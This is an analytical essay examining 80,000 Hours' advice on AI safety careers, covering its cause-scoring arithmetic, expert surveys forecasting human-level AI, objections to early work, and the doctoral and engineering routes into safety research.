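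Less evidence supports the estimate that fewer than 100 people worked on safety. AI Impacts gave sizes for a few technical teams at the end of 2016: seven research fellows at MIRI, the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers at DeepMind, and about one each at OpenAI and Google Brain. The DeepMind number came from anecdotes about hiring. More than 50 organisations had some programme on AI safety, but together they spent only $6.6 million, which would not have paid for many more than 100 people. So Wiblin's figure is plausible, even if nobody had done a proper count.

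Errors of this size hardly affect the score. The difference between $9 million and $10 million changes it by less than a tenth of a point, and if true spending had been double the estimate, AI's score would have been 0.6 points lower.

The 1 to 10% risk estimate is harder to trace because Wiblin introduced it with "we estimate" and showed no calculation. It seems to have been the 80,000 Hours team's own view after talking to researchers, rather than an average of theirs. At least one person in the field complained to the organisation in 2017 that the range was too low.

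### A worked example

80,000 Hours did not publish a cost per unit of AI risk removed. The rough estimate below uses its inputs, but the calculation is not the organisation's own.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe within a century is 5%, and the field spends $10 million a year. Suppose also that donors double this spending for ten years, at an extra cost of $100 million. If doubling the effort removes 1% of the risk, the chance of catastrophe falls by 0.05 percentage points, from 5% to 4.95%. Dividing $100 million by 0.05 gives a cost of $2 billion per percentage point.

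If the catastrophe would kill all 7.5 billion people, the same $100 million saves 3.75 million lives on average, at about $27 each. A cost that low might be an excellent reason to work on AI safety, or a sign that some of the inputs are wrong. 80,000 Hours itself warned that when a problem scores very high, the scorers may have made a mistake they haven't noticed.

Here is what happens when each input changes by a factor of ten and the others stay the same.

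| Input | Starting value | Ten times less favourable | Ten times more favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk within 100 years | 5% | 0.5%: $20bn per point | 50%: $200m per point |
| Share of the risk removed by doubling | 1% | 0.1%: $20bn per point | 10%: $200m per point |
| Existing annual spending | $10m | $100m: $20bn per point | $1m: $200m per point |
| Years of doubled spending needed | 10 | 100: $20bn per point | 1: $200m per point |

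The formula only multiplies and divides, so every row has the same effect. The input that matters most is therefore the one most likely to be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

The weakest input is the number of years, which is a hidden assumption. Neither the profile nor the rubric specified how long the doubled effort had to last to remove 1% of the risk, and a century of it would cost far more than a single year. People could at least add up the spending from budgets. The risk is much less certain than the spending, but 80,000 Hours' own range only allowed it to be five times lower than 5% or twice as high.

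The weakest input is the 1% for solvability. Nobody had observed safety research reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe, so there was no track record for estimating what more of it would achieve. 80,000 Hours wrote that solvability is typically the hardest factor to score, and that the scores usually come from judgement calls when progress needs new techniques. The rubric runs from 0.01% to 100%, and in 2017 a reasonable person could have defended several of the values in between.

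A logarithmic scale cannot represent zero or negative effects. Yet Wiblin warned that work on AI strategy could easily do more harm than good, for example by encouraging an arms race. A reader raised the same worry about technical work in the comments on Hilton's 2022 announcement of a new AI profile. The reader argued that research that makes AI systems more robust or easier to interpret also makes them easier to sell, and so might bring powerful AI sooner. A colleague replying for Hilton accepted that this was a reason to think the problem less tractable, but expected people trying to make AI safer to succeed on average. That is a fair presumption, but it concerns whether the work's effect is positive or negative, and the cost depends more on that effect than on any other number.

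The risk and the 1% are also not independent. If AI is easy to control, companies will probably learn to do it for their own reasons, and the risk is low. If the risk is high, that may be because the problem is so hard that doubling a small field would barely help. Safety research is most valuable somewhere between these cases, where the problem is hard enough that things could go wrong but easy enough for a few more people to matter. Multiplying middling guesses for the two numbers assumes that the problem is of this middling difficulty.

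### Objections to the scoring

Sadoff, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, objected that "hypothetical catastrophes can only be assigned hypothetical price tags". Sadoff also pointed out that the field could spend a hundredth as much as AI developers and still be spending enough, since the cost of good policy has little to do with the cost of building AI. This is a good reply to Wiblin's comparison of the two budgets, but it weakens the score less, because the score used only the $10 million and did not depend on what developers spent. Sadoff was also unimpressed that doubling the funding would remove only 1% of the risk. A 1% reduction would be a bargain at that price, but nobody knew whether the estimate was right.

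A score of 15 out of 16 also looks more precise than the guess behind it. 80,000 Hours told readers to take the summed scores with "a lot of salt", because adding three imprecise numbers makes the total even more uncertain. The scores implied that some problems were 10,000 times more effective to work on than others, and the organisation did not believe the real differences were so large. It also noted that a narrowly defined problem tends to score higher than a broad one, so malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole. For these reasons, it ranked problems using other evidence as well as the scores.

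Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, plotted the same scores in three dimensions in *Best problems to work on?* but disagreed with the ranking they gave. Among threats to humanity's survival, he put nuclear war first because he thought it was the most likely in the near term, followed by biotechnology and then AI. He added that AI might still come first for a research group like his own, which could do something about its neglect.

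80,000 Hours later replaced many of the numbers with phrases such as "very large" and "moderately tractable". This removed the false precision but made the ranking harder to check, because a phrase like "large impact" can cover a hundredfold difference that the old scores would have shown as four points. In *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, a reader was puzzled that some lower-ranked problems had ratings comparable to those of higher-ranked ones.

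The scores also depend on how much future generations count. 80,000 Hours said it took a longtermist perspective, so it assessed scale by asking which problems matter most for people not yet born. It acknowledged that the exchange rates between its yardsticks were extremely uncertain and sensitive to values, and told readers who disagreed to use a different definition of scale.

The rubric treats a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life every year. For a reader who cares only about the 7.5 billion people alive now, with perhaps 40 healthy years left on average, that cut saves roughly three billion healthy years in total. A billion a year for thirty years is ten times as much, so this reader should take about two points off AI's score for scale. That leaves a total of 25, which is still high. Somebody who counts all future people equally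 would add points instead, possibly many. Under this rubric, then, the case for AI does not rest entirely on distant generations, as critics usually complain. If the risk is 3% and doubling the effort has a 1% return, AI scores well even for people who ignore those generations. The score depends much more on whether those two percentages are roughly right.

Belief in a long future may not be enough either. In a later revision, *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*, 80,000 Hours accepted that doubts about whether the future will be good on balance are a reason to work on improving its quality or relieving suffering now.

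### The 2022 estimate

In August 2022, Hilton put the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI within the next 100 years at around 10%. This was the top of the 2017 range, but Hilton counted only human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Wiblin had written more broadly of a serious catastrophe, so the estimated risk rose by more than the difference between the two figures.

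Hilton called the figure an overall guess and based it on other people's estimates, made by various methods. He reported that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others well above 50%, and he was open to either being right. Drawing on new material, the profile focused on Joseph Carlsmith's argument that AI systems able to plan strategically might seek power over people. It also described surveys of machine learning researchers and recent advances in AI. By 2022, 80,000 Hours had more arguments and opinions than in 2017 but still no way to measure the risk, and the experts' estimates covered a wider range than those it had published in 2017.

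Other inputs had changed too. Hilton estimated that the world had spent around $50 million on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, and that about 300 people worked on them directly. He based the second number on a database of AI safety organisations, judging what share of each one's staff to count, and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 100 to 1,500. He also mistakenly wrote that even if developers spent only $1 billion a year on making AI more capable, this would be around 100 times the spending on safety. It would be 20 times his $50 million estimate, though it would be 100 times the 2017 figure of $10 million.

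Hilton gave no numerical scores in his summary, but the old rubric still works on his figures. A 10% risk raises scale from 15 to 16, while $50 million a year lowers neglectedness from 8 to about 6.6. He called the problem "moderately tractable", and if that still meant 4 points, the new total is about 26.6. By the organisation's own arithmetic, an extra person could do slightly less good in 2022 than in 2017, because the field's growth had more than offset the higher risk estimate.

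## When did the guidance expect human-level AI, and how much hung on the date?

80,000 Hours scored AI risk over the next hundred years, so its ranking depended on human-level AI being reasonably likely within that time, but not on a particular date. When its writers discussed timing, they gave probabilities and ranges, mostly from surveys of researchers.

### The dates in the guidance

In its April 2016 announcement, 80,000 Hours gave the timing of superintelligence only as "sometime during this century", a span of more than eighty years.

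Wiblin was more specific in his 2017 profile. He reported that AI experts saw perhaps a 10% chance of human-level AI arriving in 10 to 20 years, or between 2027 and 2037, though he didn't say whether the 10% applied to the near or the far end of that range. They also gave better than even odds of a machine as good as people at achieving its goals, even in social tasks, before the century ends. Wiblin gave no estimate of his own.

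In the text now online, which includes some later edits, Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* told readers that experts' forecasts differed greatly, and advised them to try to understand the range of plausible scenarios rather than rely on a single forecast. Brundage reported a common view that human-level AI was unlikely in the very near term, but he did not rule out surprisingly sudden advances. In an appendix, Beckstead, one of the field's main funders, listed the questions he most wanted answered, including which milestones would best track progress towards AI that transforms society, and how likely each was within 5, 10 and 15 years.

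The documents from 2019 add little. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) gives no arrival date in its discussion of why AI matters to government. It describes AI as likely to revolutionise sectors from transport to healthcare "in the coming decades", but that phrase may date from the 2023 revision. The key ideas page has also been rewritten since, so its present text doesn't show what date, if any, it gave in November 2019. Wiblin's two figures are therefore the most definite statements of the period.

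### Twenty-nine replies

Wiblin gave the numbers from only one survey. He described it as a poll of the 100 most-cited living computer science researchers, 29 of whom replied. He wrote that more than half of them saw a better than 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2050 and a better than 10% chance by 2024.

The survey is *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom. In 2012 and 2013, they invited about 550 people from four groups to take part. Two groups had attended conferences they organised or hosted, and the third was a Greek association of AI researchers. Wiblin used the fourth, the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, a narrower field than computer science.

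Müller and Bostrom asked experts about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They avoided the phrase "human-level" because they expected some experts to resist it. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption and give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine. The median answers in the most-cited group were 2024, 2050 and 2070.

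Wiblin sensibly used the most-cited researchers, who gave a later date than the survey's respondents as a whole and had less of a stake in the idea of human-level AI. People from conferences on artificial general intelligence, most of them committed to building it, supplied 72 of the survey's 170 replies. Their median year for a 50% chance was 2040, the same as the median for all four groups together.

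But only 29 of the hundred researchers replied. Even if they had been a random sample, a share of about one half would have a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way, and they were not random, since they chose to reply. Suppose that 15 of the 29 gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2050. The share among all hundred could then be anywhere from 15%, if none of the other 71 agreed, to 86%, if all of them did. Müller and Bostrom had told the hundred that the questionnaire would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everybody answered.

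People who thought the subject was nonsense had a reason not to reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI who belonged to one of the conference groups, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom emailed 17 members of the most-cited group who had not replied and pressed them to answer. Two did, and both expected human-level AI earlier than the group's median. Müller and Bostrom drew no confident conclusion from two replies. They also wrote that they had wanted to gauge perceptions, "not to get well-founded predictions".

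The sample is good enough to show that some of the most-cited people in the field, not just enthusiasts, expected human-level AI within a few decades. This was useful to know in 2017, when many readers would have taken the idea for science fiction. But the sample can't establish that the chance of human-level AI by a particular year was 10% rather than 3% or 30%.

GiveWell had written that many AI researchers assigned a substantial probability to human-level AI in 10 to 40 years, but it was also drawing on Müller and Bostrom's survey. When 80,000 Hours deferred to both Bostrom and GiveWell in 2015, it was partly relying on the same survey for both, so their agreement on dates offered little extra reassurance.

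Wiblin's own figure made human-level AI seem further off than the survey he cited did. A straight line between the group's 10% in 2024 and its 50% in 2050 gives about 15% by 2027 and 30% by 2037. He may have been counting from 2013, when the researchers replied, or deliberately discounting their answers.

### A larger survey with stranger answers

A much better survey appeared in May 2017. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to all 1,634 authors they could contact from two leading 2015 machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. The 21% response rate was lower than that of Müller and Bostrom's most-cited group, but Grace and colleagues left the subject out of the invitation so that people with strong views on it would not be more likely to answer. They also compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and found only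 small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin.

Their definition was stricter, requiring machines to accomplish every task, without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents instead answered a question about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two questions ought to have similar answers, since an occupation is a collection of tasks.

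| Survey and group | Replies | What machines must be able to do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited researchers | 29 of 100 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2024 | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, all four groups | 170 of 549 | The same | 2022 | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, "every task" | Most of the 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2025 | 2061 |
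| Grace and colleagues, "every occupation" | A subset of the 352 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 2036 | 2138 |

(The years for Grace and colleagues count from 2016, when they ran the survey.)

When the question asked about occupations instead of tasks, the date at which respondents gave even odds was 77 years later. In every region, respondents expected it to take at least 80 years for machines to replace an AI researcher, although AI research is presumably one of the tasks they expected machines to master in 45. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to manage every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take 74.

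Wiblin's "perhaps around 10%" in 10 to 20 years is reasonable under either wording, since the chance reaches 10% in 2025 under one and 2036 under the other. His better than even odds this century fit the result for "every task" but not the one for "every occupation", where the odds become even almost forty years after the century ends. The advice relied more on the 10% figure, because the case for starting immediately rested on the chance that AI would come early.

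Wiblin discussed the survey with its lead author, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in an August 2018 interview, *How well can we actually predict the future?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). She said that asking machine learning researchers directly when high-level AI would arrive was "probably pretty uninformative". She treated their answers as a small amount of evidence and thought nobody should adopt them as a main estimate.

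Grace could only guess at why the wording mattered so much. Perhaps "task" made people think of something that takes five minutes, while a surgeon has to manage a complicated situation for hours. Some may have taken human level to mean the level of a person with no training. Half of the respondents were asked for the year in which the chance would reach a given percentage, and the other half were asked for the chance by a given year. The first group consistently gave earlier dates, by roughly ten years as she remembered it. She tentatively suggested that people like to give low probabilities, which they can't do when the question supplies the probability. Previous surveys, including Müller and Bostrom's, had asked only for the year, the format that produces earlier dates.

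The researchers had not thought very hard about their answers either. Grace and her colleagues designed the survey to take about 12 minutes. A few respondents were almost certain that human-level AI would come within 10 or 15 years, and others saw almost no chance of it within a century. Yet when Grace asked how much their views differed from a typical AI researcher's, the most common answer was that they differed little.

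Older polls give more reason for caution. In a 1973 poll reprinted by Müller and Bostrom, 17% of the computer scientists chose 20 years when asked how long it would take computers to reach adult human intelligence. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, 41% of voters thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. Seven years later, the median answer among the most-cited researchers was 2050. The people and the questions differed, so this isn't clear proof that opinion had shifted, but a reader who took the 2006 vote as the expert view would have judged the urgency very differently.

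Grace did think the surveys had some value, because she expected researchers to notice if human-level AI were about three years away rather than fifty, even if they couldn't name the right year. A survey in which most researchers say "decades" is therefore some evidence that it isn't imminent, but much weaker evidence about whether it will take 20 years or 80.

### The objection that it was too early

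In the profile, Wiblin raised the objection that if human-level AI was hundreds of years away, people might build it with methods completely unlike those of 2017, and research on controlling the 2017 methods would be obsolete.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had made a version of the objection in a September 2016 article for *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes how he arranged for an association of AI researchers to put one question to 193 of its fellows. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when it would be achieved. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 said never. Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

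The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people worried about AI as evidence that experts weren't worried. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about danger. Müller and Bostrom had asked about it, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. Bostrom had written that he was not claiming any breakthrough was near, and he thought the survey medians put too little probability on later dates.

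They were also right that the two surveys mostly agree. Somebody who expects even odds of human-level AI by 2050, and superintelligence some time after that, would have ticked "more than 25 years" in 2016. So would somebody who sees a 10% chance of superintelligence within 20 years but thinks a later date more likely. Etzioni allowed only one answer per person, so his survey can't measure how much probability researchers gave to an early arrival, which is what matters for Wiblin's argument. His survey still had a better response rate than the one Wiblin used, 41% against 29%. Its finding that a quarter of the fellows thought superintelligence would never come is harder to dismiss. Only about 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said that the chance of human-level AI would never reach 50%. Some of the gap must come from Etzioni asking about superintelligence instead, but Müller and Bostrom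 may also have heard from too few sceptics.

Etzioni replied in November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and maintained that scientists should assess the risk using data. He wrote that "time will tell" on the rest.

Wiblin gave three replies of his own to the objection that the work was premature, and they don't all depend on the date in the same way.

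He first argued that if there was a 10% chance of human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, it was worth starting now in case that happened. Dafoe and Russell supported this kind of caution with an example from nuclear physics. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The example is a good warning against certainty, but one case doesn't show how often such things happen. Jumps as large as the one nuclear weapons brought seem to be very rare, judging by a search of the history of technology by Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts. Nuclear weapons increased the energy of explosives by as much as about six thousand years of earlier progress would have done. The next biggest jump they found, in superconducting materials, equaled about a hundred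 years of progress.

This reply would fail if people knew that human-level AI was 50 or 100 years off, because there would be no fast scenario to prepare for, but nobody could know that. A reader who thought 2080 the most likely date could still give the 2030s a probability of a few per cent, and the reply would keep some force in proportion to that probability.

Wiblin's next reply addressed people who did expect a long wait. He argued that even if human-level AI was at least 50 years away, nobody knew how hard the control problem was, and solving it might take a series of insights, each depending on the last. In that case, a thousand researchers who started late might not catch up with a hundred who started early. Two writers had made a similar argument in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected human-level AI later than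 most AI scientists did, but still wanted research to begin because they thought several decades of research and coordination would probably be necessary.

Whether this reply works at 50 years depends on how long the series of insights takes. If it takes 30 years and human-level AI is 50 years away, people can wait 20 years and still finish. If human-level AI is 100 years away, they can wait 70. After waiting, they would also know more about the kind of machine they were trying to control. Starting in 2017 is essential only if the series takes about as long as the time available. A series that long is possible, and nobody could say in advance how long it would take. The reply also assumes that early insights will apply to machines built with later methods, which the objection disputes. The reply has real force at 50 years but little at 100, except for insights general enough to hold for any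 intelligent machine.

Last, Wiblin repeated that people could build up the field in 2017 even if their research turned out to be useless. People trained in the field would train others, and organisations would exist when they were needed. Of the replies, this one is the strongest if the wait is 50 years, because it doesn't depend on early research staying useful after methods change. The young researchers of 2017 would be near retirement by then, but their students would be in charge. Over a hundred years, the field would have to keep its purpose and funding through several generations. A smaller group could probably sustain it for less money, so the reply justifies having a field but not recruiting heavily for it.

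Brundage also thought it was worth acting early on policy because some questions were easier to deal with while AI was less advanced and fewer people had fixed views or interests to defend. This reason could still apply if human-level AI were 50 years away, although rules that governments agree on so early may be obsolete or forgotten by the time they matter.

A later date would have made little difference to AI's place in the ranking. The answers about "every occupation" suggest a little less than even odds within a hundred years. If that is half the chance 80,000 Hours had in mind, the risk of catastrophe in that period also halves, and AI loses 0.6 points out of 27 on 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale. The date mattered much more for an individual deciding how to spend the next ten years.

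### Ten years of preparation

Wiblin suggested that technical research might suit readers who could complete a doctorate at one of the top 20 programmes in computer science or a similar subject, though he did not insist on the doctorate. For people who couldn't enter a senior policy position directly, he and Brundage recommended working up to one gradually. Neither compared the time these routes would take with the forecasts.

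The table below does so, assuming that a doctorate takes five or six years, a master's degree takes two, and a capable official needs 10 to 15 years to reach a senior post. None of these assumptions comes from 80,000 Hours.

| Reader in 2017 | Preparation | Ready in | Working years before 2027 | Working years before 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New graduate who takes a doctorate | 5 to 6 years | 2022 to 2023 | 4 to 5 | 14 to 15 |
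| Student with two years left who then takes a doctorate | 7 to 8 years | 2024 to 2025 | 2 to 3 | 12 to 13 |
| New graduate who takes a master's degree and rises in government | 12 to 17 years | 2029 to 2034 | None | 3 to 8 |

If human-level AI had arrived in 2027, someone who began a doctorate in 2017 would have had a few years to contribute, while a future senior official would still have been in a mid-level job. By 2037 both would have been in a position to contribute, though the official would only just have become senior.

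The government figures are the least certain. Brundage thought people could advance very quickly because so few were competing for the jobs, and encouraged them to apply for key roles as soon as they opened. According to the revised text of *Working in US AI policy*, some people who understood government careers expected ambitious entrants to reach influential roles much faster than usual, but others said promotion was slower than in other industries. 80,000 Hours also made a very simple estimate that the average federal employee in Washington spends 6% of a career in the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of permanent officials. That is 2.4 years out of forty. 80,000 Hours guessed its readers would do better than average, but an official's few senior years might still not coincide with the years when AI policy mattered most.

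The advice to prepare slowly therefore made sense only if most of the value lay in scenarios where human-level AI was more than ten years away, and for policy perhaps more than fifteen. This is an inference, and the closest explicit statement was Brundage's remark that it would "likely be years" before putting long-term AI policy into practice, as opposed to researching it, became especially critical. He therefore suggested that people without clear credentials spend the next few years gaining knowledge and experience. The long routes also made sense only if what people learned would still be relevant when they finished. For a doctorate in machine learning, this meant that the methods of the 2010s, or something close to them, would have to lead to human-level AI.

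This partly conflicts with the first reply to the "too early" objection. The chance of AI within 10 to 20 years was a reason to start at once, but many readers who did so would not be ready for much of that time. If AI came quickly, the people best able to respond would be those who already had a doctorate or a policy job in 2017, and experienced engineers who could retrain quickly, in one later case in about six weeks.

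The long routes were still defensible on Wiblin's numbers. A 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027 leaves a 90% chance that it comes later or never, and in those cases a well-trained researcher would usually be more useful than one who had rushed. Somebody who graduated in 2017 and worked for forty years would retire in 2057, after the median date given by Müller and Bostrom's most-cited group and just before the median date for "every task" in Grace and colleagues' survey. For a reader who took those dates seriously, five years of study was a small part of the time left. The advice was weakest for people whose only useful contribution would come at the end of a long route, because they had the most to lose if human-level AI arrived early.

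### How the dates look in 2026

The surveyed researchers gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024 or 2025, depending on the survey. Both years passed without a machine that could do most people's jobs, which is consistent with the forecasts, since an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. The researchers' shorter-term forecasts are easier to check, and some were too early while others were too late. They expected machines to match people at the video game Angry Birds sooner than at almost anything else, but people were still substantially better in mid-2018. They estimated that machines would be able to write a high-school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT was writing passable ones by the end of 2022.

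Wiblin's range begins in 2027. 80,000 Hours changed its strategy in 2025 to concentrate on advanced AI, and it now writes with much more urgency. In February 2026 Qureshi wrote that the world was on the cusp of AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks, and that this AI might make the world unrecognisable within decades or less. Such AI would be less capable than the machine in either survey, because it could match people across a wide range of tasks and still be far from able to do the work of most professions.

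Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of 413 participants in an AI forecasting contest, has used a much more demanding standard. In a recent interview with Wiblin, she saw a meaningful chance that the next 23 years will bring as much change as the last 10,000, as AI automates all intellectual activity. Her forecast covers upheaval in society as well as what machines will be able to do, and "meaningful" could mean anything from 10% to better than even odds.

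Qureshi treats a modest threshold as very close, while Cotra gives an extreme one an uncertain chance of being reached over more than two decades. Neither forecast can be converted into Wiblin's 10%, and the two have different implications for someone choosing a career. A student who starts a six-year doctorate in the autumn of 2026 will finish in 2032. On Cotra's horizon that leaves most of two decades for useful work, but if the largest changes come in less than a decade, as Qureshi allows, much of the time to influence them will have passed by then.

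## What did it tell people who wanted to do technical safety research?

For most of the period, 80,000 Hours told would-be safety researchers to aim for years of doctoral study, usually in machine learning. In November 2018 it added a second route for programmers who could qualify within months and in some cases needed no retraining.

### The route through a doctorate

At the start of 2016, 80,000 Hours' current advice was its career review of December 2015, which drew on conversations with leading academics, the head of MIRI and managers at AI companies. 80,000 Hours divided the field into strategic research, forecasting and technical research, and thought it had room for economists, philosophers and historians as well as computer scientists and mathematicians. It said all three kinds of work required people who cared a lot about the issues, enjoyed philosophical questions and liked doing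 research. For technical research, readers should also have a master's or doctorate in computer science or mathematics from a top-20 programme, or realistically expect to do well in one.

Whether someone could get into a leading doctoral programme was a test of ability more than of credentials, since 80,000 Hours also wrote that people could sometimes skip the doctorate. It was a sensible proxy because these programmes select for research promise. But a good programmer who had never done research would probably have failed the test, or assumed they would.

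80,000 Hours also warned of a professional risk, because most academics did not yet respect the subject or treat it as part of their own discipline. But it noted that people who left the field had quite good options, especially in the technology industry. That must have reassured computer scientists more than historians, who faced the same scepticism but did not have the same industry jobs open to them.

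*AI safety syllabus* (Leike, August 2016) turned the general test into a course of study for undergraduates and people moving in from other subjects. Its reading list covered machine learning, statistics, game theory and philosophy, with formal logic and complexity theory as less closely related options. It included twelve chapters of a deep learning textbook and seventeen of the standard AI textbook, and Leike wanted readers to do plenty of the exercises. Ideally, they would study both mathematics and computer science, choose harder classes over easier ones and theory over applications, and publish at least one paper at an international conference during a master's degree, even if that delayed the degree.

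Leike called a doctorate "generally an excellent idea" and said people usually needed one to get hired as a researcher. He recommended machine learning, statistics or another subject close to AI, a narrower range than the computer science or mathematics suggested in the 2015 review. He advised students to master their area first and turn to safety later, perhaps in the last year or two. The page was later edited, and since April 2024 it has had a note at the top referring readers elsewhere for up-to-date material.

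Wiblin's 2017 profile presented the need for technical researchers as more urgent. He wrote that few people were able to do the research and that there was more money than researchers to spend it on, so it could be one of the most valuable things a suitable reader could do with their life. He kept the top-20 test and linked to a career review for details. He accepted that the mathematical roles would not suit many people who cared about the problem, and suggested they consider management, communications or operations, since around half the staff even at a research organisation do other work.

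80,000 Hours published a separate review of the machine learning PhD, by Richard Batty, in June 2017. The copy now online, *Machine Learning PhDs*, contains later edits but still has salary figures from that month. Batty considered machine learning one of the best doctorates for anyone with a quantitative background who wanted to do good. He reported that admission depended almost entirely on evidence of research ability. He thought it was worth delaying graduation to finish a research paper, but that raising a grade average above about 3.6 out of 4 did little to help.

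He warned that an American doctorate took five or six years on low pay, that many students found it a psychological struggle, and that anyone who dropped out lost most of its value. The field might also become crowded, since about 700 students had signed up for MIT's introductory course. He suggested that readers test whether they would like the work by talking to doctoral students, then taking an online course, then trying to replicate published results, before committing to an internship or a master's degree.

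Batty mainly added a much stronger case for the fallback. Machine learning engineers, including those without doctorates, earned a median of $150,000, and a graduate could also apply the skills to medicine or poverty. A reader who was only half persuaded about AI risk therefore had other reasons to enrol. But Batty labelled the review a shallow investigation and based it mostly on people who had finished such a doctorate or were still doing one, so he probably heard too little about what happens to those who leave.

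### What DeepMind wanted in March 2018

When 80,000 Hours interviewed Leike in March 2018, he was a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team. He recommended a machine learning doctorate because the field most lacked people with that training. DeepMind wanted to hire more of them, but too few were also excited about safety. Leike was describing his own employer's needs, and other teams might have had different ones, but for readers who wanted to join DeepMind's safety team, it was the best information available.

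He valued a doctorate less for the degree than for the research skills that usually came with it. He had noticed that people who tried to become independent safety researchers early on tended not to succeed. Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, ran a year-long residency that gave similar experience, and industry labs sometimes hired students halfway through a doctorate.

Leike asked for less mathematics than his syllabus had suggested. He said that theorists had to be extremely good at it, while people running experiments needed the fundamentals, such as eigenvectors and the central limit theorem, but did not usually have to prove theorems. He did not think anyone had to be a mathematical genius. He had moved from theory to experiments himself after deciding that experimental work was neglected and easier to make progress on.

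Wiblin introduced his interview with Leike as partly a response to an earlier one with Dario Amodei, who led the safety team at OpenAI. Leike and Amodei disagreed about how to tell whether someone is suited to research. In Leike's account, Amodei's test was to quickly build the models in recent papers and see whether the results came out right and whether it was fun. Leike thought this test missed too much, and would look for somebody who mulls over unanswered questions in their spare time and can explain a new idea clearly. He pointed out that DeepMind employed research engineers to do much of the building, and that they did not strictly need doctorates.

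Leike's objection makes sense for researchers, but Amodei's test was close to the actual work of an engineer. Eight months later, 80,000 Hours published a guide built around the test.

### The guide for engineers

Catherine Olsson wrote 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) with the organisation's staff. She had left a doctorate in computational neuroscience to work at OpenAI as a software engineer, and had since moved to Google Brain. She wrote that some teams wanted software engineers and didn't mind if they knew no machine learning, while others wanted engineers who could build machine learning algorithms and find out why they weren't working.

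The entry conditions were the same for both:

- a bachelor's degree in computer science or another technical subject, or comparable experience
- programming strong enough to pass a software engineering interview at Google
- a wish to work on AI safety
- in most cases, readiness to live in or near London or San Francisco

A reader who met them could apply for the first kind of job immediately. For the second, Olsson advised learning the basics from an online course for a few hours a week, or persuading a manager to allow some working time for it. She then recommended at least 200 hours of focused practice, and probably more for a beginner, a figure based on the experience of people who had already made the change. That is five weeks of full-time work, or 40 weeks at five hours a week.

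She advised the reader to spend those hours picking a branch of machine learning that a particular team used, reading a few dozen of its main papers, and writing working versions of a few well-known algorithms. The reader didn't need to invent anything, keep up with the latest papers, or even concentrate on safety. Old algorithms are better for practice because the reader can check their own versions against other people's results. The reader could also use the finished programs as evidence in a job interview.

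Olsson wanted readers, before starting this stage, to send a specific study plan to the team they hoped to join, so that its manager could cut anything the job did not require. In the accompanying interview, *PhD or programming* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), she explained that people often scared themselves with enormous reading lists, and that half or two-thirds of a typical plan turned out to be unnecessary. She suggested replacing a goal such as learning reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error to earn a numerical reward) with getting one named algorithm to play Atari games, because it would be obvious whether they had succeeded. This was almost the opposite of the syllabus, which began with textbooks.

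The guide included these examples of vacancies.

| Employer | Role | Machine learning experience needed? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety team | Software engineer | No |
| MIRI | Software engineers | No |
| Ought, a small research organisation | Research engineers | No |
| OpenAI safety team | Machine learning engineers | Yes |
| DeepMind | Research engineers, on at least two teams | Yes |
| Google AI | Research software engineers | Yes |
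| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Research engineers, for one or two years | Yes |

Seven job advertisements are not much to base a career path on, and Olsson warned that these positions would eventually fill. She suggested that people who couldn't find one take a related job elsewhere and move into safety research later. Readers later complained about how hard such jobs were to get.

### Six weeks of practice

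The guide's case study was Daniel Ziegler. In January 2018 he was a strong programmer who knew only the basics of machine learning. He asked Amodei how to get onto OpenAI's safety team, and Amodei sent him a list of about 50 important papers on deep reinforcement learning, compiled by a colleague, Josh Achiam. Ziegler and a housemate then worked on the list full-time for around six weeks.

They got through 20 to 30 of the papers, reading each for about an hour and a half and discussing it for another half-hour. That comes to between 40 and 60 hours, so even in six ordinary working weeks the reading would have filled no more than about a quarter of the time. Most of the rest went on programming. They implemented algorithms from two families:

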